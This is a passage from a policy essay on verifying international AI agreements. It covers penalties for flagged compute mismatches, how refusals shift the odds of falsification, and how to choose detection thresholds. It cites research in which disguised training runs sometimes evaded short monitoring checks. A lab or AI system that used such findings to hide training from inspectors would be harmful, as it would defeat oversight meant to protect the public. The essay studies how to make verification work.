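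The last option is a partial penalty, meant to stop a lab from cheating through a series of small, ambiguous violations. This seems hard to justify after a single flag, because if the chance of falsification is 23%, about three quarters of the penalties would fall on honest labs.

### Who decides, and what a refusal shows

The inspectors who found a mismatch shouldn't decide whether the lab broke the rules, since they may be reluctant to accept that they made an error. They can report the evidence to a panel of technical experts, who judge whether the lab's explanation is adequate. A regulator or court would then decide on penalties under domestic law, and the member states would decide under a treaty.

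Baker and colleagues point to the standing commissions that some arms control agreements use to settle ambiguities and technical violations. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on monitoring AI training, Daley (2026) imagines a joint US-Chinese secretariat that would compare the records and ask for access when they suggested a violation. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

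A single flag, with only a 23% chance that the lab falsified its records, would not meet the "more likely than not" standard of proof that sports arbitrators applied to the Moscow laboratory's data. Two independent flags would meet it, but one in ten labs punished on that evidence would be honest.

If a lab refuses to explain a mismatch, inspectors could presume a violation, as Baker and colleagues say happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Alternatively, an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The second rule is fairer, because a lab might refuse in order to protect a trade secret or a government contract.

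A refusal is stronger evidence of falsification when fewer honest labs would refuse. Suppose half of cheating labs would refuse, but only 5% of honest ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds of falsification by 10, raising the chance from 23% after one flag to 75%. If 25% of honest labs would refuse, the chance rises only to 38%.

An agreement can reduce honest refusals by giving labs another way to answer. The IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a state restrict access to protect sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still get credible assurance. In certain cases, a state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. A lab that won't show its code could likewise offer a re-run on sealed machines. If it rejects every alternative, inspectors have much better grounds for suspicion.

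### How much uncertainty to accept

Any threshold misses some cheating or flags some honest labs, and usually does both. The table shows three possible thresholds for the 90-day electricity comparison at the example site. It assumes a standard error of 5% and that 1 site in 100 is hiding a run like the example site's.

| Flag an excess above | Honest sites flagged | Hidden run flagged | Chance that a flagged site is hiding the run | Size of run with an even chance of passing |
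|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 16% | 90% | 5% | 0.9 million accelerator-hours |
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 62% | 21% | 1.9 million |
| 3 standard errors | 0.13% | 24% | 64% | 2.8 million |

You can't use statistics to choose between these rows. Daley makes the same point about the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three or seven inspections a year. He argues that each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from seismology.

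The case for tighter checks is that a missed run may be impossible to undo. Daley writes that if inspectors find a run only after the lab has trained and copied the model, the agreement has provided information but no warning. A lab can also learn from loose thresholds how much it can safely hide.

The argument for looser checks is that false alarms and intrusive inspections also do harm. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents at home use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. Better monitoring technology can make this worse, because it also lets the other side infer more from the same data.

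Supporters and opponents of an agreement can both cite real evidence. During the test ban debate, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that this was possible, and supporters stressed how difficult it was. Research on hidden training could be used the same way. An opponent of an AI agreement could cite how often Kimpson and colleagues' best disguise hid training from a five-minute check. A supporter could reply, citing the same paper, that a full day's monitoring caught most of those runs, and that in small-scale tests the disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computing.

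An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that arms control methods of counting and capping weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology like AI, and that countries are really competing over inputs such as computing, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to treating AI models like missiles, but a weaker one to checking records of computing, since computing is one of those inputs.

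A partial solution is to use a sensitive check routinely and save intrusive methods for the sites it flags. With a threshold of one standard error, the first check would flag 90% of hidden runs like the example site's, and a second, independent check would clear most of the honest sites that were flagged. But about 17 honest sites would face the closer inspection for every hidden run that did. A rival state might also exaggerate doubtful mismatches to get a look inside a site.

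Daley wants governments to settle some of these arguments through joint tests before they negotiate. The tests would use agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. An international group of seismologists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from several countries including China, also calls for more testing to find arrangements both governments could accept. The tests could start with questions Daley lists, such as how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.
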